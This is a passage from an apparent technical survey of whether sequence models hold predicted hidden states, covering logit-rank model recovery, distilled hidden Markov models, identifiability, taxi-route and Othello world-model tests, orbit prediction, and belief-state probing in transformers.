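The closest pairs of histories suggest that the table's dimensions group texts largely by subject and genre, although ten examples are too few to conclude much. The row for a passage about an airfield in Nigeria was closest to the row for one about a Canadian air base that had become a municipal airport. A plot summary about a murder was closest to another plot summary with a killing in it. But a passage about airline deregulation was closest to one about Green parties.

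### Recovering the model from queries

The theorem shows that a model with low logit rank has a small set of matrices, but finding them is a separate problem, and samples of text are not always enough to solve it. The noisy parity task has only two dimensions, yet cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can learn the hidden selection of digits from examples. An input-switched network can produce these examples, so under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every such network from its outputs.

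Golowich and colleagues therefore give the learner more access by letting it submit any text and receive the logits of every possible next token. If the logit rank is exactly d, their algorithm finds an accurate copy in time that grows polynomially with the vocabulary size, the text length, the required precision and d. Accuracy is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of texts.

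The algorithm follows the proof of the theorem. For each length, it keeps a list of histories and a list of futures. It samples texts from the model and also adds one token to the texts it already has. Whenever a new history and future raise the rank of the small table, it adds them to the lists, which can happen at most d times for each length. When it finds no more such pairs, it solves linear equations for the matrices. It may miss a dimension that matters only for very rare texts, which is why the copy is not exact.

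Real models have only approximately low rank, and errors in the matrices could grow as the algorithm multiplies them together. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (December 2025), by the same three researchers, extends the guarantee to this case. A model has ε-approximate logit rank d if tables of rank d match its logits with an average absolute error of at most ε. The average is over histories and futures drawn from the model's own text, with the last token of each chosen at random. Given the same kind of queries, the new algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its error is at most a polynomial in ε, d, vocabulary size and text length.

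The theorem's bound is useful only if ε falls as 1/d to a large constant power. For OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues measured the average error at ranks from 5 to 500 and found that it fell approximately as 1/d^0.1. At this rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many dimensions. Even if the bound were only ε times d, it would grow as d^0.9 at the measured rate, so adding dimensions would make the guarantee worse. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the theorem and the data. The algorithm may still work better in practice than the bound suggests, since the theorem has to cover the worst case.

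They tried a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a network with about 8 million weights that writes children's stories. The recovered model had rank 4,000 and produced readable but odd text, including "One day was a little girl". If we wrote it out as an input-switched network with unrestricted matrices, the matrix for a single token would have 16 million entries, about twice the number of weights in the original network. It is encouraging that queries can recover a working generator, but this generator is not a simpler description of the network. We also can't tell from a few sample sentences how closely its probabilities match the original's.

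The theorems assume access to the full set of logits, which limits who could use these methods. Users don't have that access if a provider releases only the text or the probabilities of a few top tokens.

### Distilled hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is an older and simpler kind of state-space model. It moves at random among h hidden states and emits a token at each step. One table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a second gives the probability of each token in each state:

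p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) and p(yₜ | zₜ)

Here zₜ is the hidden state and yₜ is the token. An observer who sees only the tokens can maintain a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, and update it with Bayes' rule. The update resembles that of an input-switched network, because each token selects a matrix that multiplies the belief. The observer then rescales the result to sum to 1. The main difference is that the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, whereas in an input-switched network the logits are a linear function of the state.

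A hidden Markov model with two states can have a high logit rank, because taking the logarithm of a weighted average is not a linear operation. Conversely, an input-switched network needs 21 dimensions to copy 20 random binary digits, but a hidden Markov model needs a separate state for each of the roughly one million strings it might have to repeat.

Researchers distil a hidden Markov model from a language model by sampling a large amount of text from the language model and fitting the two tables to that text. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) did this for GPT2-large and Gemma-2B, using 10 million samples from each and 4,096 hidden states. For GPT2-large, sampling took about 18 hours on one graphics processor and fitting took two more. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the tables have about 220 million entries, a modest saving compared with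 the network's 774 million weights.

The model's memory is also limited to at most 12 bits, because all it retains about the past is its current hidden state, which is one of 4,096 (2¹²). Doubling the number of states adds only one bit. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes almost 16 bits, so the model can't reliably remember even a single arbitrary token from earlier in the text, let alone several names or the steps of an argument.

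We expect such a model to predict tokens poorly, and experiments with hidden Markov models trained directly on human text support this. Researchers measure the fit by perplexity, where 100 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (2020) cites earlier results by Buys and colleagues on a standard collection of news text. Their model with 900 states had a perplexity of 284.6. An extended version, which added a recurrent network and dropped the hidden Markov assumptions, reached 142.3 with the same number of parameters. The assumptions therefore increase the average prediction loss by about one bit per word. To reduce this loss, *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* describes a model with 32,768 states that uses only 256 of them at each step.

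More states don't always help. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) compares several models distilled from a language model. One had 16,384 states but used structured tables, so it needed only about as much computation as an ordinary model with 1,024 states. Its perplexity was not significantly better. Adding neural components consistently improved the fit. A transformer layer or a fine-tuned GPT model helped more than a linear layer, but a hidden Markov model that includes either is no longer a simple alternative to a transformer.

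Researchers still use hidden Markov models because they allow exact calculations about the future. Weng and colleagues wanted GPT2-large to avoid toxic text. Calculating the chance that a passage will turn out to be toxic would require adding up every possible continuation, which is impossible for the language model itself. For the hidden Markov model, a short recursion gives the exact answer, provided that the toxicity score is a product of one weight per token. They then adjusted the language model's probability for each candidate token:

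adjusted p(next token) ∝ p(next token under the language model) × p(non-toxic text under the hidden Markov model)

The test used 10,000 prompts, with 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 25% to about 3%, while perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, rose only from 25.6 to 27.5. Generation took about 10% longer. For Gemma-2B, fitting the hidden Markov model to 10 million samples instead of 1 million gave slightly better results.

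In these experiments, the hidden Markov model only has to predict a coarse property of the text, while the language model still proposes the words. Weng and colleagues do not report how well the hidden Markov model predicts tokens alone. Some of the improvement may come directly from the word weights, which penalise a toxic word as soon as it becomes a candidate. Using the same weights without the hidden Markov model would show how much its predictions of later text contribute. Toxicity often depends on a few words and the general tone of a passage, so a 12-bit memory may be enough to predict it, even though 12 bits are far too few to reproduce the text.

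## Can the wrong states fit the right outputs?

A state-space model can predict every output of a system correctly and still have the wrong states. Take a fair coin. One hidden Markov model of the coin has a single state, which emits heads half the time. Another moves at random between two states that each emit heads half the time. Both models give every sequence of n flips a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so nobody could distinguish them by recording more flips. The one-state model is simpler, but it could be wrong, because someone might be switching between two fair coins.

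### The same outputs in other coordinates

Even a model with no redundant states has rivals that fit equally well. A linear state-space model has the form

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ
yₜ = C xₜ

where xₜ is the state, uₜ the input and yₜ the output. Let S be any invertible matrix, and let x′ = Sx be a new state. Substituting S⁻¹x′ for x gives

x′ₜ₊₁ = (SAS⁻¹) x′ₜ + (SB) uₜ
yₜ = (CS⁻¹) x′ₜ

In the original model, an input affects the output k + 1 steps later through the product CAᵏB. In the new model, this product is CS⁻¹(SAS⁻¹)ᵏSB. Every S⁻¹ cancels the S beside it, which leaves CAᵏB. If the new model's starting state is also S times the original's, the two models give identical outputs for every input.

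Input-switched affine networks have the same freedom, since S cancels before the softmax. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the state was (x, 1), the logit of 0 was x, and reading a 0 or a 1 changed x to x/2 + 1 or x/2 − 1. Now let

p = (2 + x)/4 and q = (2 − x)/4

These two numbers always add up to 1. The matrix S is [¼, ½; −¼, ½], and the new transition matrices are

A′(0) = [1, ½; 0, ½]
A′(1) = [½, 0; ½, 1]

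Reading a 0 moves half of q to p, and reading a 1 moves half of p to q. The logit of 0 is 2(p − q), which equals x. After 00, for example, p is 0.875, q is 0.125 and x is 1.5, so both versions give a logit of 1.5.

One modeller might describe x as a fading tally of recent tokens, and another might describe p and q as degrees of belief that the text is mostly 0s or mostly 1s. No text could be evidence for one description over the other, although they sound like rival theories.

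### What minimality settles

A model is minimal if no model of the same kind with a smaller state gives the same outputs. Requiring minimality rules out the two-state coin. A classical result of control theory is that any two minimal linear models with the same outputs are related by some matrix S. The outputs therefore determine the number of dimensions and anything else that S can't change, such as how quickly the effect of an input fades, but not what each coordinate stands for.

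Hidden Markov models are more constrained, because their tables must contain probabilities and most choices of S would produce negative numbers. Ted Petrie proved in 1969 that, under fairly general conditions, two hidden Markov models with the same number of states and the same outputs differ only in how the states are numbered. One condition is that some token must have a different probability in every state, and the two-state coin does not meet it.

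Checking whether two such models agree can require long texts. By a standard result, models with h and h′ states agree on every text if they agree on all texts of up to h + h′ tokens. For two models with 4,096 states each, as in the toxicity experiments, this limit is 8,192 tokens.

These theorems assume that the modeller knows the exact probabilities and has chosen the right kind of model. Minimality is a preference for simple descriptions, and the system itself may not be minimal. For example, a network may keep distinctions that never affect its outputs.

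Philosophers of language have argued about a similar problem with grammars. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes Gareth Evans's toy language, in which ten names and ten predicates combine into 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has learned the meaning of each sentence separately. W. V. O. Quine and Crispin Wright doubted that behaviour could reveal which kind of speaker someone was. Evans replied that we could teach the speaker one sentence containing a new name. Someone who knows the rule should then understand the new name with the other nine predicates.

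Evans's test can distinguish the two grammars because they agree only on the original 100 sentences. Models related by S agree on every input, so no new word would distinguish them.

### When two pasts share a state

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages from the 1950s, defines states without choosing coordinates. Two pasts share a state exactly when the system treats every continuation the same way after both. For a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects strings, this means accepting the same continuations after both pasts. The smallest deterministic automaton for a language has one state for each group of pasts with the same accepted continuations, so for any two of its states, it accepts some continuation from only one of them. In a language model, two pasts share a state when every continuation has the same probability after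 both, and they then have identical rows in Golowich and colleagues' table of logits.

Researchers applied this idea to recurrent networks before transformers. In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tested which strings a trained recurrent network accepted, built an automaton from the results, and searched for strings that one accepted and the other rejected. They used the network's hidden states to guide the search.

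But the continuation that separates two states may be long. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, then in more than 99% of the possible states no column is full and every move is legal. A program that chose columns at random, without keeping track of the state, would therefore get a nearly perfect score for next moves.

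Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that predicts exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence must have recovered the automaton. But high next-token accuracy, even 99%, is weak evidence about the model's states, because the remaining errors may be the only places where the states matter.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on transformers. They used the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan to generate routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as north or south-west. The true state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

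The first test checked whether the network treated two routes as equivalent when they reached the same intersection with the same destination. A pair of routes passed only if, in 30 continuations sampled after one route, the network gave every move a probability above 1% after the other route. A second test took continuations that are legal from only one of two states and measured how many of them the network also treated as legal from only that state. A third test replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones to simulate detours.

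| Training routes | Legal next moves | Merging score | Separating continuations recognised | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with noise | Nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. With a 1% chance that a detour replaced each move, the shortest-route network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of the test routes would have contained a detour. About a third failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make the network produce an impossible route.

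A behavioural model fitted to this network's ordinary routes would have had the same weakness. It could have predicted nearly every move on familiar trips, but the modeller could not have told from those trips what happens after a detour.

The random-walk network's merging score was perfect when the continuations were one move long, but fell to 50% when they ran to the end of the trip. The full test is very strict, though. If the continuations average 60 moves, each pair has to pass 1,800 checks, so an independent 0.04% chance of failing each one would make about half of the pairs fail.

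The training data mattered in the board game Othello too. A network trained on synthetic games had a merging score of 98%, while one trained on championship games scored close to zero. With detours at 10% of moves, 97% of the first network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the second's. Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a merging score of only 21%. The language models tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

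### Does the network have a map after all?

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that best explained the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have needed flyovers. When they instead reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the result was much closer to the real map. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

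Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the hidden states of the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the hidden states at each intersection and used these averages to identify the taxi's position on new rides. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the hidden state by subtracting the vector for the current intersection and adding the vector for another. The network then chose the move that led to the destination from the new intersection in 93% of 200 trials, and in none without the edit.

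According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails because thousands of intersections share a small part of its hidden state. Late in a long trip, the signal for the true position weakens, and the network may output a move that is legal only at some other intersection. This could also explain the strange reconstructed map. Vafa and colleagues' comparison rules out random errors as the cause, but the network systematically confuses particular intersections with one another.

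In the merging test, these slips look the same as a missing map. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. They then kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination. The merging score fell from 98% for destinations up to four moves away to 17% for those more than 60 moves away, so most of the difference must have come from the difficulty of the continuation.

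The behavioural result still stands, because the network does treat some of these pasts differently, and an exact model of its outputs has to keep them apart. But those differences don't show that the network has no map. We also can't settle the matter by checking whether the hidden states are identical. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that prompts with the same answer still produced different hidden states in all three language models tested, even when the prompts differed only in their separators, such as an arrow instead of a colon.

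For the shortest-route network, the two methods largely agree. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of its intersections. But Vafa and colleagues had trained a probe on a network of this kind, and it identified the current intersection correctly 91% of the time, so the result depends on how one reads the hidden states.

Longer training helps somewhat. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes instead of one. An ordinary transformer had a merging score of 65% and produced valid routes 85% of the time when random detours replaced 75% of its moves. Also training the network to predict its own next hidden state raised these figures to 71% and 95%. Another training method gave a merging score of only 32%, but the network produced valid routes 87% of the time with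 the same detours, slightly more often than the ordinary transformer. A low merging score therefore does not reliably predict how a network will cope with changed conditions.

Tests of single moves remain common despite these problems. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that language models partly recover the rules of planning tasks after suitable training, but it measures this by whether they can classify single actions as valid and leaves longer tests to later work.

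### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Two very different descriptions of planetary motion make nearly the same predictions. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Newton later derived the ellipses from a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position for solar systems that were not in its training data.

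Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. If it already kept track of masses, relative positions and velocities, this should have been easy, because the force is a simple function of them. The predicted forces were poor. They also used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), whereas the true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. When a comparison model received the true state, the program found the correct law from its predictions every time.

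The strange formulas add little evidence beyond the wrong forces, since a formula search may return nonsense for any poor predictions. The experiment also measures what the network learns easily in a new task, and the network might predict orbits from a state that is hard to convert into forces.

In their Othello experiments, networks trained to reconstruct the board often produced wrong boards that allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. These networks seem to have grouped boards by which moves were possible next, which is the Myhill–Nerode test limited to one move.

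In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits partly to how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and leaving the network to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the networks better at correcting their own errors.

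What these networks learned depended on context length. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Long contexts also gave more accurate predictions, so the network that encoded Newton's force best did not predict best.

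Two positions are enough for Newton's law because, over a short time step h,

r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) − h²GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r is the planet's position relative to the Sun, M is the Sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. For a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and h = 0.2, this becomes 1.96 r(t) − r(t − h). A rule that simply continues the circle has 2cos(0.2), or 1.9601, in place of 1.96. The two rules are almost impossible to tell apart as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, the multiplier in Newton's rule would fall to 1.92, while the other rule would go on tracing the old circle.

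The two descriptions also have equivalent states. If we know the Sun's mass, we can calculate a planet's ellipse from its position and velocity, or its velocity from the ellipse, its position on it and its direction of travel. This is a change of coordinates like the one from x to p and q, except that it isn't linear. Velocity never appears in the data, but a network can compute it from successive positions. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete apply a general theory of how to reconstruct unobserved variables from the history of a few observed ones, and find that small transformers can learn such reconstructions from noisy data.

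Results from a differently trained network support the idea that orbits alone lead most naturally to Kepler's regularities. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that frequencies in a network's internal variables followed Kepler's relation between an orbit's size and its period, with an exponent of −1.4991 (the exact value is −1.5). This relation follows from Newton's law, but a network can learn it without representing any force.

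### Observations that narrow the choice

Comparing longer continuations distinguishes models that agree only about the next token, as Golowich and colleagues found with LinGen. A modeller studying conversations could likewise compare predictions several turns ahead.

Unusual inputs reveal differences between models that agree on familiar text, as a new name did for Evans's grammars and detours did for the taxi networks. But a network may also fail on an unusual input because it can't use a state it does have. Researchers can check for this by keeping the past fixed and making the continuation gradually harder, as Beckmann and colleagues did.

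If two models make the same predictions for every possible text, only an intervention inside the network can show which is right, as with the two ways of computing parity.

Even an internal test can't distinguish x from the pair p and q. If a network's hidden states encode p and q along separate directions, a linear probe can also recover x as 2(p − q), and any edit that changes x changes p and q to match. So researchers looking for a predicted state inside a network usually check whether it is a linear function of the hidden states, and don't expect to find the modeller's own coordinates.

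## Do networks trained on a known process hold the predicted states?

To check whether a network holds a predicted state, researchers need to know what the right state is, so they design the process that generates the training data. They choose a small hidden Markov model, generate sequences from it, and calculate the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to the model's unseen states after each sequence. They then train a transformer on the sequences alone and look for those probabilities in its activations.

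### What an ideal predictor has to believe

The ideal predictor knows the hidden Markov model's probabilities but sees only its tokens. Let η be the predictor's belief state, written as a row of probabilities. Let T(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. After the token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

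η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries of η T(x).

Suppose there are two states that each persist with probability 0.9. The first emits A with probability 0.8 and otherwise B, and the second emits A with probability 0.2. Then

T(A) = [0.72, 0.08; 0.02, 0.18]

where 0.72 is 0.8 × 0.9. Starting from even odds, η T(A) is (0.37, 0.13). Dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives a belief of 0.74 in the first state for the next step. A second A raises it to about 0.84. A long run of As brings it to about 0.87 but no higher, because the process might always have just switched.

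The belief can therefore serve as the predictor's state. It can take infinitely many values, even though the process that generates the text has only two states.

The set of reachable beliefs is sometimes a fractal, a shape with similar detail at every scale. For example, if the two states persist with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the belief starts at even odds, the belief in the first state is always between 0.551 and 0.568 after an A, and between 0.432 and 0.449 after a B. The range after an A splits according to the token before it, into 0.551 to 0.553 if that token was a B and 0.566 to 0.568 if it was another A. Each token further back splits every range into two smaller ones with a gap between them. At a persistence of 0.9, the ranges overlap and the beliefs fill the interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

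### The Mess3 experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that started this line of work, reported in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits a different one of the tokens with probability 0.85. A belief about the three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The reachable beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle.

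Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its final hidden state, a vector of 64 numbers, after every possible input. They used linear regression to fit a probe that turns this vector into the three probabilities that make up the correct belief. When they plotted the probe's outputs, the fractal appeared in the triangle.

A regression with 64 input variables might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs worked almost as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. The probe therefore can't produce the fractal from arbitrary pairings of inputs and beliefs.

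Mess3 has a drawback as a test of whether networks track states, however. If b is the belief that the latest token came from a given state, the probability that the next token is that state's favourite works out at

1/3 + 0.66 (b − 1/3)

The next-token probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal. Any network that predicts Mess3 well has to compute them, so the fractal could appear in the final layer even if the network tracked only its next output.

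### Different beliefs with the same prediction

A better test uses a process in which different beliefs lead to the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. After 01, the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 10, because the random digit could equally have been the 1 or the 0. But if the next token is 0 in both cases, 010 must be followed by 0 and 100 by 1.

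The actual experiment used a process that repeatedly emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The probe failed on every individual layer, including the final one, but recovered the beliefs when it read all the layers together. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched the distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. Since the researchers fitted the probe to the true beliefs, the 0.95 mostly reflects how well it fitted. The important finding is that a fit was possible at all, because the network's next output alone doesn't contain the information.

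Training on the next token could plausibly lead to this result, because a distinction that doesn't matter for the next token may matter for the one after it, which the network is also trained to predict. A recurrent network would have to keep the distinction, since it carries information forward only in its hidden state. A transformer has access to the earlier tokens, so it could also compute the distinction later. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the same task perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, even though training produces one.

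### How attention computes a belief

The update formula works through the tokens one at a time, whereas a transformer processes all of them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how the two fit together in transformers with a single layer. They propose that attention starts with the long-run probabilities π and adds a separate correction for each token in the context:

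r = π + Σₛ [p(present state | token s) − π]

Each token's correction does not depend on the other tokens. In Mess3, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x with every step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. At x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, so a token five steps back has about 5% of the influence of the latest one.

The two-state example shows how this differs from Bayes' rule. One A raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.74, a correction of 0.24, and that correction is multiplied by 0.8 at each later step. After two As, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.19, or 0.93, while Bayes' rule gives 0.84. After three, the sum is 1.09, which is too large to be a probability.

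Piotrowski and colleagues found the pattern their formula predicts. The attention weights fell with distance at about the expected rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. After attention, the hidden states formed a different fractal from the one formed by the correct beliefs. The next component, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately, transformed this fractal into the correct shape. The formula matched best when each state emitted its most likely token with a probability of up to 0.6, and less well when the tokens were more informative.

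They could also test the theory on a case where it implies that a network with one attention head will fail. If x is above 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, and the corrections have to alternate in sign with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce the alternation, but two heads with opposite effects can. Networks with one head formed an incomplete version of the beliefs and made worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed both problems. This is better evidence about the mechanism than a probe provides, because the theory implied which change to the network would matter.

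The finding also limits what a belief model explains. The beliefs follow one another as the update formula requires, but these networks recompute each belief from the tokens instead of updating the previous one. In Marr's terms, the model is right at the computational level but only partly right at the algorithmic level, because it correctly predicts the states the network holds but not how the network computes them. Piotrowski and colleagues acknowledge that deeper networks may work differently.

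### Other architectures and stranger processes

If the beliefs come from the task, networks of other designs should hold them too. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, on three processes. The first was Mess3. The second, Bloch Walk, can be generated by a model with a single quantum bit, but not by any hidden Markov model with finitely many states. No finite quantum system can generate the third, Moon, but it still has a small model whose state is a vector updated by matrix multiplication, with entries that need not be probabilities.

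A linear probe recovered the predicted geometry from both kinds of network on all three processes, and fitted randomly initialised networks much worse. The networks need only ordinary vector arithmetic, so nothing physically quantum happens in them. The result suggests that hidden Markov models are too narrow a class of candidate models, because someone who looked only for probabilities over a finite list of states would have missed the small state that the networks had learned for Bloch Walk.

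*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares networks on a process with five unseen states. Mamba had an average error of 0.024 bits and a transformer 0.049, but an LSTM failed at the task, and its final layer contained almost no linear information about how uncertain the correct belief was (R² of 0.004). This need not contradict the positive result for LSTMs, because Riechers and colleagues claim only that networks represent the beliefs when they have learned to predict well. Uncertainty is also a nonlinear function of a belief, so a linear probe could miss it in a network that represents the belief itself.

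### Processes with several parts

Real text presumably depends on many unseen variables, and the number of dimensions in a joint belief about them grows exponentially as variables are added. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes in parallel, three versions of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk. They gave each combination of the five outputs its own token, 432 in all, with nothing to indicate that a token had parts. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 242 dimensions. Because the processes are independent, five separate two-dimensional beliefs contain the same information in only 10 dimensions.

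After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, where joint beliefs would have needed 135. The parts occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. A network four times as wide gave similar results, so limited width doesn't explain the compression. The softmax may explain some of it. The log-probability of a combined token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five parts, so a network can produce the right logits by adding five separate contributions. Shai and colleagues note that in these processes each part's belief corresponds exactly to a prediction for that part's next output. The experiment is therefore evidence about how networks arrange their predictions, but it can't show that they track anything beyond those predictions.

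They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so the beliefs about the five parts become correlated, and keeping them separate loses information. The networks still compressed their hidden states to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, the networks later expanded their hidden states into more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. Researchers may therefore find separate variables in a network even when the true process doesn't fully separate into parts.

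*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to processes that interact, as the speakers in a conversation do. Each agent is a small random machine that receives the other's tokens and emits its own. An observer who sees both sides can still keep a separate belief about each agent. Probes recovered both beliefs from a transformer's final layer with an R² of at least 0.992. When three to five agents passed messages around a circle, the hidden states needed almost exactly as many dimensions as separate beliefs do, while joint beliefs would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

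Removing one agent's tokens from the data had the opposite effect. The observer then has to guess what that agent emitted, and each guess bears on both agents, so the observer can no longer track its beliefs about the two agents separately. In one set of processes, the ideal belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the networks' hidden states grew from an average of 16 to 27. A behavioural modeller who records only one side of an exchange may likewise need a larger state than one who records both.

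### Present or in use?

A successful linear probe shows that someone could calculate the belief from the hidden state. It doesn't show that the network learned to represent the belief or that its predictions depend on it.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) shows that probes can recover the correct beliefs about a process's unseen state without a trained network. He trained small transformers on processes with four unseen states and six tokens, and varied how clearly the tokens revealed the state. Probes on these networks recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.93 in the clearest case and 0.78 in the least clear. But probes on untrained networks of the same design did about as well, and so did probes given only the last four tokens. In the middle case, the KL divergence from the correct belief was 0.025 for probes on both trained and untrained networks, and 0.011 for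 probes given only the four tokens.

Even an untrained network mixes recent tokens into its hidden states, which is enough for a probe to recover the belief if it depends mostly on recent tokens. The states in these processes persisted with probabilities between 0.25 and 0.7, so the distant past mattered little. In the original Mess3 experiment, states persisted with probability 0.9, which may be why training made a clear difference there. Probe results therefore need to be compared with results from an untrained network and from a short stretch of raw text.

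To find out whether a network uses a belief, researchers have to change that belief and observe the output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this with the 2024 Mess3 network. They moved the final hidden state along the probe's directions until the probe's output matched a chosen belief, then checked whether the network's prediction changed accordingly. They compared probes fitted by ordinary regression, which the original study had used, with probes fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. As a reference, they searched for the directions that best control the output.

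| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for controlling directions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe that read the beliefs best had almost no effect on the output. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. If we split the variation in the hidden states into uncorrelated directions, each direction's weight is

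w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Take one direction with variance 5 and covariance 0.5, and another with variance and covariance both equal to one in a million. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.1 and 1, so the nearly motionless direction dominates. If λ/n is 0.01, the first weight hardly changes and the second falls to 0.0001. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. A minute shift along it was enough to change the probe's reading, and the network's output did not respond.

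These results correct the founding experiment but don't overturn it. The network does have directions that steer its output close to the Bayesian prediction, and ridge regression came within 29° of the ones the search found. But the near-perfect picture of the fractal came from directions that play no part in the output. Along the directions the network uses, the fractal is visibly distorted and the reading error is about 40 times as large.

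Emneby and colleagues intervened at the last point before the network computes its logits, where a direction that affects the output must affect the next-token probabilities. In Mess3, these probabilities determine the belief, so the experiment can't distinguish a belief the network uses from its prediction of the next token.

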